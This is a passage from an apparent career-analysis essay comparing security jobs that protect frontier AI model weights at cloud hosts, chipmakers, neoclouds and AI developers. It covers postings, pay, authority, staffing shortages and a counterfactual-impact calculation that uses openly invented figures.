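Amazon's *Security Engineer, AWS Security* would look for flaws in the systems behind Amazon's rented servers, including Nitro. Amazon says these systems support both generative AI and the millions of customers on its ordinary cloud. Its *Security Engineer, Platform Security (Firmware, Hardware, Virtualization), AWS Security* would do similar tests on physical devices and virtualization software. In either job, finding a serious flaw could protect Claude as well as many online shops.

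Another Amazon job is further from the models. The *Sr. System Development Engineer, Infrastructure Security, Annapurna Labs*, a role posted by August 2025, secures the computers Amazon's engineers use to design Trainium chips. An intruder there could steal chip designs, as Linwei Ding did at Google, or perhaps alter a design before manufacture. Amazon doesn't mention model weights or frontier customers in the posting, but Anthropic runs Claude on Trainium.

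Google's security staff help decide what equipment may enter its data centers. The *Security Engineer, Data Center Network Device Security* covers network equipment, and the *Security Engineer, Data Center Platforms, Technical Infrastructure* covers hardware platforms more broadly. Both set security requirements and review firmware, so they can catch a design flaw before Google installs thousands of devices that have it.

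At Microsoft, frontier AI is only a small part of what a security team supports. The job listing *Principal Security Engineer* (2026) is for a group that provides infrastructure for more than 200 online businesses, including Xbox Live, Office 365 and the Azure cloud. Another Microsoft listing, *Senior Hardware Security Engineer*, is for an engineer who would help test secure boot and attestation, which could matter to an AI developer or to a company that stores payroll data.

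NVIDIA's jobs are also general, but they may help protect more frontier models than a job at a single data center, which is closer to the weights. The *Senior Hardware Security Architect, GPU* designs and tests the security of the GPUs themselves. The *Senior Systems Software Security Engineer, Data Center Systems* works on start-up, attestation, recovery and remote management.

NVIDIA is also a host, through its DGX Cloud service. The service's *Principal Security Data Engineer, Infrastructure Security Engineering, DGX Cloud* combines security records from more than 250,000 GPUs. This could help staff connect warning signs that different systems have recorded separately. In Ding's case, Google failed to connect such signs until it was too late.

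Two of the shared jobs concern buildings. Amazon's *Senior Colo Physical Security Engineer* (2026) works in its colocation division, where Amazon rents space in another company's data center and depends partly on that company's guards and doors. Amazon's *Security Systems Engineer* is on a team that provides cameras, access controls and equipment for destroying storage media to all AWS data centers.

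The last of the 23 jobs, Fluidstack's *Security Engineer, Corp IT*, covers general corporate security. This work is further from the weights, but an attacker may begin with an employee's laptop or a stolen office login.

### What the sample can't measure

By these counts, about 30 percent of the 23 postings are for jobs close to frontier developers' machines, 65 percent for jobs on shared foundations and 4 percent for jobs in general corporate security. These shares don't describe the workforce as a whole. The sample favors hardware and data-center jobs, so it contains far fewer corporate ones than a complete list would. Six of the postings are from Fluidstack.

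Postings also show who companies want to hire, not who they already employ. A stable team guarding a large Anthropic cluster might not advertise for years, while a growing neocloud advertises constantly. One posting can cover several jobs, and contractors employ many of the guards.

Hyperscalers' job postings probably make them look further from frontier models than they are. Amazon runs the New Carlisle data center for Anthropic, which needs security staff, but Amazon may hire them through general postings and assign them to the site later.

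### Chip location verification

Engineers who work on attestation could also build location verification, which checks roughly where a chip is. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a new challenge, and the chip signs an answer with its secret key. The server measures how long the answer takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 2 milliseconds is at most about 300 kilometers from the server.

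Network delays can only make a chip look farther away, so a fast answer can confirm that the chip is close, but a slow one doesn't prove that anyone has moved it. The method also fails if someone extracts the chip's key, because they could then keep the key near the trusted server and move the chip elsewhere.

To protect model weights, a developer could refuse to send decryption keys to any chip outside an approved area. This would hinder a thief using a machine in another country, but not a technician in the approved building. Governments could use the same location checks to look for smuggled chips, so the number of these jobs depends partly on whether governments require the checks.

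The work needs people who understand chip keys, firmware and attestation. NVIDIA advertised a job for an attestation specialist at $224,000 to $356,500, or a higher range starting at $272,000. It favors applicants who have designed rules for judging attestation reports. The job isn't specifically about location, but a location check would need similar rules about which answers to accept.

### Pay and entry requirements

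| Job | Base pay | Experience | Link to frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, platform hardware security | $405,000 | 8 years preferred | Secures Anthropic's training machines |
| OpenAI, first-party hardware | $230,000–$385,000 | 7 years, or equivalent accomplishments | Secures hardware for OpenAI's future models |
| Fluidstack, infrastructure | $182,000–$224,000 | Production code and security controls; no minimum years | Serves large AI labs |
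| NVIDIA, GPU hardware | $184,000–$287,500 | 5 years | Indirect, through GPUs sold to developers and hosts |
| Amazon, platform security | $159,000–$202,000, according to a job board | Less than 5 years | Indirect, through shared cloud hardware |
| Amazon, chip-design infrastructure | Not listed | 4 years | Indirect, through Trainium |

Anthropic's salary is above the top of most host and chipmaker ranges in the sample, though NVIDIA's higher range for attestation specialists may exceed it. A related Anthropic job on operating-system security also had a high salary, at $300,000 to $405,000. These figures leave out equity, which can be worth more than the salary, and the jobs differ in seniority.

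Pay seems to depend more on the employer than on how close the job is to the models. Microsoft AI, Microsoft's own model developer, pays a *Member of Technical Staff, Security Engineer* $139,900 to $274,800 in most of the US. A principal engineer in Microsoft's cloud hardware group gets almost the same, $142,800 to $274,800. Someone who moves from shared infrastructure to a model developer may therefore get a large raise at Anthropic but little or no raise within Microsoft.

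Most of the jobs don't appear to need a government clearance. One exception is Microsoft's *Principal Technical Program Manager* (2025), a job managing hardware security projects. It requires a US Top Secret clearance, which normally only US citizens can get. Microsoft also has its own background check for some cloud staff. Its *Senior Principal Product Development* job, a hardware role outside security, requires the check on hiring or transfer and every two years afterward.

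Applicants to OpenAI may instead need a particular legal status under export control law, because the US can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee as an export to that person's country. The law generally treats permanent residents like citizens for this purpose. A foreign engineer might therefore qualify for Anthropic's job but face delays or a refusal at OpenAI.

### Who can change what

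The people who write a chip's requirements have some of the most lasting influence. The engineer hired for *Principal Hardware Security & Platform Engineer*, a posting listed under Microsoft's Yammer, would own the requirements documents and set the technical plan for future security hardware. If a junior engineer reports a weakness in a finished chip, this person can prevent it in the next generation.

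Developers try to influence the same decisions from outside. In a posting about secure start-up, Anthropic seeks an engineer to refine requirements with server makers and work out which changes are "desirable and feasible". The engineer would also publish work for Linux, the operating system that many servers use, so other companies could benefit without a contract with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Security Software Engineer, Platform Integration* would build software that uses the evidence better hardware provides.

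Developers can also influence hosts through the security terms in their contracts. Fluidstack's *Director of Security* would run physical security at all the company's sites for $300,000 to $400,000 a year. The director would also prove that Fluidstack meets "customer security schedules", the lists of security duties attached to contracts, and deal with customers' security teams during audits and site inspections.

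Oliver Habryka doubts that Anthropic can check who enters its hosts' buildings. Fluidstack, a neocloud that works with Anthropic, expects customers to inspect its sites. But it doesn't say whether inspectors can see live camera feeds or original entry logs, and a visit the host had prepared for wouldn't reveal a theft that its leaders had planned.

A security chief can agree to stricter terms, choose the guard company and decide which protections to fund first. The chief can also contribute to standards, as Fluidstack's did for the SL5 draft. But the chief may still lack the authority to delay a new site, and a delay could lose the company a customer. When Fluidstack recruits for any of these jobs, it also emphasizes building computing capacity faster than anyone else.

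A senior architect has less control over money but can change the way many other people work. According to Hirai's *Meet an NVIDIA Cloud Security Architect Keeping AI Safe*, Laura Seletos, a principal cloud security architect at NVIDIA, works with product teams to add protections early in development. Her team sees the same problems in different products and can design one solution for all of them. The profile is on NVIDIA's blog and doesn't mention any product team refusing to add protections.

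Early-career engineers mostly find and fix particular flaws. In Amazon's platform security job, they would review devices, attack them in tests and describe the likely threats. This work can matter a great deal if a flaw is on thousands of servers, but someone else usually decides how soon to install the fix. Engineers who automate a check can have a lasting effect without a senior title, because the check keeps running after they leave.

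Rank matters less during an incident if the employer has given the person on call clear authority. A host's on-call engineer might be able to disconnect a suspicious server within minutes. But if the server is running a customer's training job, the engineer may need the customer's permission, and waiting for it could give a thief more time. OpenAI's on-call staff faced a similar problem in June 2026, when they received a warning about the company's models but let the tests continue. Contracts and emergency plans need to specify in advance who may stop the work.

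Even a senior engineer might only provide evidence for a decision that someone else makes. OpenAI wants its hardware security engineer to show whether a machine is ready for use, with evidence that "can support launch decisions", but doesn't say that the engineer can block a launch. An applicant who cares about having that power could ask what happened the last time security staff wanted a delay.

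Fluidstack promises staff much more freedom, with "no permission required" to work outside their main role. A new employee there could make a large difference quickly, especially since the company says it is building its security program from scratch. But that freedom is risky in a company that guards weights, and it conflicts with rules such as two-person approval.

### Shortages and moves between employers

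The research firm Omdia audited 50 neoclouds and found that 43 percent were seeking network engineers and security specialists to fill urgent gaps, according to BizTechReports' *Neoclouds Not Ready for AI Networking* (2026). This is consistent with the weaknesses that SemiAnalysis found in its tests.

Omdia's figure combines security staff with network engineers, so it doesn't show how many of these companies lack security staff in particular. A fast-growing company may also have vacancies simply because it keeps opening new sites. According to Omdia, some neoclouds began as bitcoin miners or web hosts, so their staff may have had little reason to learn how to protect a frontier model. Omdia also found that more than a third of neoclouds minimize their liability in contracts. Those companies would bear less of the cost of a breach, which gives them less reason to pay for experienced security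 staff.

Developers recruit from the same pool of people. Anthropic prefers applicants who have secured large cloud systems, worked on chip security or dealt with hardware suppliers. OpenAI wants people who have shipped or secured servers, accelerators or network equipment. Several years at a cloud company or chipmaker could give an engineer that experience and prepare them for a developer's hardware team.

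People can also come to this work from less specialized jobs. Seletos began as an application developer, then worked as a security tester and as a consultant to large companies and the US government, among other jobs. She joined NVIDIA with expertise in cloud services and trained in AI after she arrived. Her career is one example of a chipmaker hiring an experienced security specialist who still had to learn about AI.

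The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Platform Hardware Security* lists Anthropic's $405,000 job as a way both to have direct impact and to build skills. Some jobs at hosts and chipmakers could fit the same description. But if their best engineers regularly leave for AI developers, the developers' hardware teams may become stronger while the hosts and chipmakers keep having to train replacements.

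## How much difference does one more security hire make?

If a cloud engineer leaves Amazon for Anthropic, Amazon hires a replacement, and Anthropic would have hired someone else if the engineer hadn't applied. The difference a person makes by taking the job is therefore usually smaller than the value of the job. It may be close to zero at a company that would have paid for the same protection anyway.

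### The case that companies will do the work anyway

Large hosts can afford security. An op-ed in CyberScoop cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave together invested nearly $400 billion in data centers in one year. One more security hire is hard to notice at Microsoft, which had the equivalent of 35,000 engineers working full time on security, according to its *Securing our future* (2025).

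Hosts also lose money when attackers get in. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at a record $4.99 million, 12 percent more than a year earlier. IBM (2026) attributes 63 percent of the costs to lost business and to detecting and escalating the breach. In Uptime Institute's *Data Center Security Survey 2025* (2025), most data-center operators expected to spend more on cybersecurity and only 3 percent expected to spend less.

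Microsoft's figure covers the whole company, so we can't use it to work out how many people protect AI clusters. The program behind it began only after the 2023 breach of Microsoft's email service, according to Petri's *Microsoft Reinforces Cybersecurity Commitment in Latest Secure Future Initiative Report*. After a breach, a company can't take back a stolen copy of a model the way it can replace a stolen password.

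An average breach is also cheap for companies this size. About 80,000 of them would cost $400 billion. IBM's average is for ordinary breaches, and the theft of a frontier model could cost a host far more. Still, more than 60 percent of the 162 operators that estimated their costs for Uptime Institute put their most costly incident at $100,000 or less, and about 1 percent put it above $50 million. Losses like these give a host little reason to prepare for the rare theft that would harm many other people.

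### What a host doesn't pay for

IAPS argues that companies are likely to underinvest in security because some of the harm from a breach falls on competitors and on national security, which economists call an externality. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, makes the same argument about companies in general and calls the underinvestment "rational". A company can therefore spend too little for society while making a sensible choice for its shareholders. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Economics* traces many security failures to wrong incentives rather than technical errors.

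Suppose, using invented numbers, that a host can buy a protection for $10 million a year that cuts the yearly chance of a model theft from 2 percent to 1 percent. A theft would cost the host $500 million, the developer $1 billion and everyone else $3.5 billion. The protection would save the host an average of only $5 million a year, so the host turns it down, even though it would save all of them together an average of $50 million a year.

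A contract can solve part of the problem by making the host cover the developer's loss. The protection would then save the host $15 million a year, so the host would buy it. But the host would still turn down an equally effective protection that cost $20 million, because nobody in the negotiation represents the public. Many neoclouds also limit their liability in contracts, so the developer still bears its own loss.

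Hosts also struggle to charge more for good security if customers can't tell it from bad security. That is one reason IAPS wants a common standard.

Gekker and colleagues estimate that AI developers could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years by paying for it themselves, but that SL5 would take at least five years and need active help from national security agencies. Their timetable is slower than the SL5 Task Force's. Each extra layer of protection costs much more than the last, while more of the benefit goes to society. They add that global competition may discourage companies from spending on security. Some of them have a commercial interest in the public-private partnerships they recommend, but the economic argument doesn't depend on their estimates.

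At the lower levels, a new hire may mostly speed up work that the company already plans to do. If an engineer gets a host to adopt a protection three months early, and the protection lowers the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point, the engineer prevents about a quarter of a point of risk in total. If the host would never otherwise have adopted it, the engineer prevents a full point every year. The higher levels offer more chances to add protections that would otherwise never be adopted, but the company is also more likely to refuse to pay for them.

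Companies seldom publish the security features they turned down, so there is little evidence about refusals. One possible example is that neither Intel nor AMD has promised to fix the TEE.fail attack. A fix would probably slow every buyer's processors to protect a minority of buyers. That fits the underinvestment argument, but guarding the building may also be cheaper than a fix. But the small Nvidia group behind the H100's confidential computing shows that a few employees can sometimes change what a chipmaker sells.

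Customers push hosts to improve security, for example through contract terms. Government pressure is weaker. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) points out that no federal agency is responsible for data-center security, and calls for a way to coordinate the agencies involved. The evidence is consistent with hosts paying for ordinary security but tending to leave out expensive protections that mostly benefit others.

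### Comparing four jobs

The counterfactual effect of taking a job is the difference between what happens if a person takes it and what happens if the next candidate does. For theft of model weights, a rough estimate multiplies three numbers:

- the share of all theft risk that passes through the employer's systems or products
- the fraction of that risk that one good hire would remove
- the part of this improvement that a replacement would not have achieved

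The numbers below are invented, and serve only to show how the calculation works.

| Employer | Share of theft risk | Cut from one hire | Part a replacement would miss | Counterfactual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.00003 |
| Chipmaker | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.0004 |
| Developer | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.0015 |
| Small neocloud | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The shares add up to more than 1 because one theft can involve several companies, such as when an intruder at a neocloud uses a flaw in a chip's firmware.

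If the total chance of theft were 5 percent a year, the neocloud hire would lower it to 4.975 percent. At that rate, preventing one theft would take about 4,000 years of one hire's work, compared with about 13,000 at the developer, 50,000 at the chipmaker and 670,000 at the large cloud. Even the neocloud hire's effect is small, though a single theft could do enormous damage.

The neocloud comes first because the example assumes a small team with basic problems to fix and few good applicants. The large cloud comes last despite its 30 percent share of the risk, because it already has many engineers and can easily hire another. Plausible changes to the numbers reverse the order:

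| What changes | New calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The neocloud holds only an old model | 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.001 | Neocloud falls below developer |
| The neocloud's managers postpone most fixes | 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.001 | Neocloud falls below developer |
| The developer has another finalist who is almost as good | 0.50 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00025 | Developer falls below chipmaker |
| A chip architect gets a major protection into the next generation | 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.006 | Chipmaker rises above neocloud |
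| A senior engineer at the large cloud secures the management network on every frontier cluster | 0.30 × 0.03 × 0.6 = 0.0054 | Large cloud rises above neocloud |

One more security hire is estimated to make about three times as much difference at the neocloud as at the developer, but a modest error in any one number could eliminate that gap. The neocloud estimate is about 170 times the one for the large cloud, but a job at the large cloud with unusual authority can make as much difference as the neocloud job. Two jobs at the same company can therefore differ more than two typical jobs at different companies.

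The reduction in theft risk from one hire is probably the hardest number to estimate. Dividing the total reduction by headcount doesn't help much. If Microsoft's 35,000 full-time equivalents removed all of its theft risk in equal parts, each would remove about 0.003 percent, far less than the 0.1 percent in the example. But most of them presumably do work unrelated to model weights, and the few whose work is related may each matter a great deal.

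The share of risk that passes through the hosts also changes over time. Thiergart expects developers to move the copies of weights on researchers' own machines back into data centers. That would give thieves fewer ways to steal weights through an employee's laptop, so the hosts' share would grow.

A security hire adds more than a replacement would if they bring something scarce. Security experience is scarce within AI safety, but a cloud company already has plenty of it. However, 80,000 Hours writes that far fewer security professionals focus on worst-case scenarios than on modest harms, so a hire who worries about stolen model weights may still add something by choosing different problems to work on, if managers allow it. If the company can't find anyone else for the job, the hire's whole contribution counts for as long as the post would have stayed empty.

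A complete comparison would also account for the other job changes that a hire causes. The runner-up for a job at Anthropic may go to a bank, or to a neocloud that badly needs security staff. The successful applicant leaves an old job, which matters if that job also involved protecting weights. The calculation covers only theft, so someone who mainly worries about sabotage would need different numbers.

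### How one weak host can undo the work of the others

The comparison treats each employer's share of the risk as fixed, but those shares depend on each other when a developer keeps copies of the same model at several hosts.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* describes three ways that separate efforts can combine. Under "total effort", they add up, as when several builders strengthen one wall. Under "best shot", only the largest effort counts. Under "weakest link", only the smallest effort counts, as when an enemy can enter a city at the lowest point of its wall. Copies of one model at several hosts are close to the weakest-link case, since a thief needs only one copy.

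In Varian's model, each party pays *c* for each unit of effort *x* and receives a value *v* if the system stays safe, which happens with probability *P*. Each party chooses the effort that maximizes *v* × *P* − *c* × *x*. In the weakest-link case, *P* depends only on the smallest *x*. If three hosts of an AI model put in 9, 8 and 3 units of effort, the first two could cut theirs to 3 and save money without making the AI model less safe.

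Varian finds that the party with the least to gain from security relative to its costs sets the level for everyone, because nobody has a reason to do more. In practice, a hyperscaler has many other customers to protect, so it won't cut its security to match a careless neocloud. But it may see little point in an expensive extra measure for a model that a thief could steal more easily elsewhere.

Adding parties makes a total-effort system safer, because it benefits from whoever can defend it most cheaply, but makes a weakest-link system less safe, because each new party could be the least motivated. Anthropic has dozens of computing contracts. If many of its hosts hold complete copies of its best models, each new host adds some risk that better security at the existing ones can't offset.

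The hosts' incentives differ from the developer's. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* adds a "weakest target" case, in which an attacker hits only the least protected party. A host may be content to be slightly safer than its competitors, since that may be enough to escape harm. But the developer loses its weights whichever host the thief chooses.

Microsoft warns that when defenders close one path, attackers move to the next. Suppose a thief would have an 8 percent chance of success at a neocloud, 6 percent at a second host and 1 percent at a hyperscaler. If an engineer cuts the chance at the neocloud to 2 percent, the thief goes to the second host, so the thief's chance of success falls by two percentage points rather than six. The next engineer would then do the most good at the second host. This makes the neocloud's high score in the comparison less certain,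 especially when attackers can choose among many hosts.

Varian's analysis also gives some support to people who work on standards. He finds that making a party pay whenever the system fails generally isn't enough in the weakest-link case. A negligence rule works better. Under that rule, a court sets a required level of care, and only a party that falls short has to pay. A security standard could define that level for AI hosts.

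### Speeding up AI, concentrating power and losing sight of safety

A developer may refuse to rent a cluster that fails its security audit, so an engineer who fixes the failures can also help the host sell more computing power. If more computing power speeds up AI development, some of that engineer's work makes the wider problem worse.

Most security jobs probably do little to speed up the development of frontier models. While chips are scarce, a developer that rejects one cluster over its security will look for another, and another customer will probably take the first. The engineer may therefore affect where a model runs more than how soon it exists. Some jobs have a larger effect, such as making confidential computing faster, which lets a protected system do more work with the same chips, though no more than it could do with the protection off.

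The objection applies at least as strongly to security work at AI developers. A security engineer at a developer helps one company train and release frontier models, and good security may persuade governments and large businesses to buy them. Critics have made the same complaint about safety-minded people who joined AI developers in other roles. At a hyperscaler, much of the benefit of security work goes to customers that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

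Security can also leave powerful models in the hands of a few people. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that AI could help whoever controls it seize power, even if it is secure and does what its developers intend. Someone who expects the leaders of a company or government to misuse AI might therefore hesitate to help them guard it.

Weak security wouldn't distribute that power fairly, though, because the groups most able to steal a frontier model are states and organized criminals, who are unlikely to share it. 80,000 Hours also warns that attackers could exploit weak security to give a model secret loyalties before trying to take power. Countries will find it hard to agree on limits for AI if they can't secure the machines and check what others are running on them.

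Two-person approval, attestation and logs that an outside auditor can read limit the people in charge as well as thieves. But a system that lets the chief executive bypass every check protects the weights while adding to the executive's power. This concern is equally serious at developers and hosts, and may be greatest at a company like Google, which is both, because no separate company controls the machines.

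A person's own priorities can also change. Someone who joins a cloud company to protect frontier models may, after a few promotions, care mainly about its products and share price. If one in ten people lost their original aim each year (an invented rate), about 59 percent would still have it after five years. This matters for someone who plans to train at a large company and move to more important work later, because the plan depends on still wanting to move.

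An engineer who stops caring about AI risk will still install updates and check firmware, but will increasingly do what a replacement would have done. Most of the difference the engineer makes then disappears, unless the employer couldn't have filled the job. The risk of ceasing to care seems similar at hosts and developers. Fewer colleagues at a host than at a developer may think about catastrophic risks, but a developer's employees may own shares that rise in value when the company moves faster. In either place, it may help to decide in advance what would be a reason to leave, and to ask a friend outside the company to bring it up every year.

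### Questions to ask an employer

Candidates can replace some of the invented numbers with better guesses by asking about the particular job. Even basic questions are worth asking, such as who does the security work. When Uptime Institute asked operators to name up to three groups that mainly carried out their cybersecurity plans, 57 percent named data-center operations staff and only 43 percent named a dedicated cybersecurity team. In the same survey, 38 percent said they let vendors or other outside companies connect to their data centers' internal networks.

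| What the answer helps estimate | Question | Answer that suggests a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Share of theft risk | Do the machines or products this team protects handle complete frontier models? | Yes, including current models |
| Share of theft risk | If this team's protection failed, what would still stop a thief? | Very little |
| Cut from one hire | How many people do this work now, and is it their main job? | Few, or only operations staff with other duties |
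| Cut from one hire | Which serious problem has waited longest for a fix, and why? | The team lacks skilled people, but has the money and permission |
| Cut from one hire | Which outside companies can connect to the internal network, and who can cut them off? | Several can connect, and this team can disconnect them |
| Part a replacement would miss | How long has the job been open, and could another finalist do it? | Several months, with no other suitable finalist |
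| Part a replacement would miss | How much time could I spend on risks that customers haven't asked about? | A fixed part of each week |
| Speeding up AI | Does the team's bonus depend on opening new sites on time? | No |
| Concentrating power | Who reviews senior executives' access to sensitive systems? | Someone who doesn't report to them |

Hosts often can't name their customers, so a candidate who asks about frontier models may struggle to get a "yes". The candidate can instead ask whether any customer has stricter security terms than the standard contract, and whether this team has to implement them. Current and former employees may be more candid about delayed fixes than the hiring manager, who is trying to fill the post.

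A candidate comparing two offers can do the calculation twice for each, once with the most optimistic numbers the answers allow and once with the most pessimistic. If one job's lowest result is above the other's highest, the choice is fairly clear as far as theft is concerned. More often the ranges will overlap, and then it makes sense to give more weight to which job the candidate would be better at.
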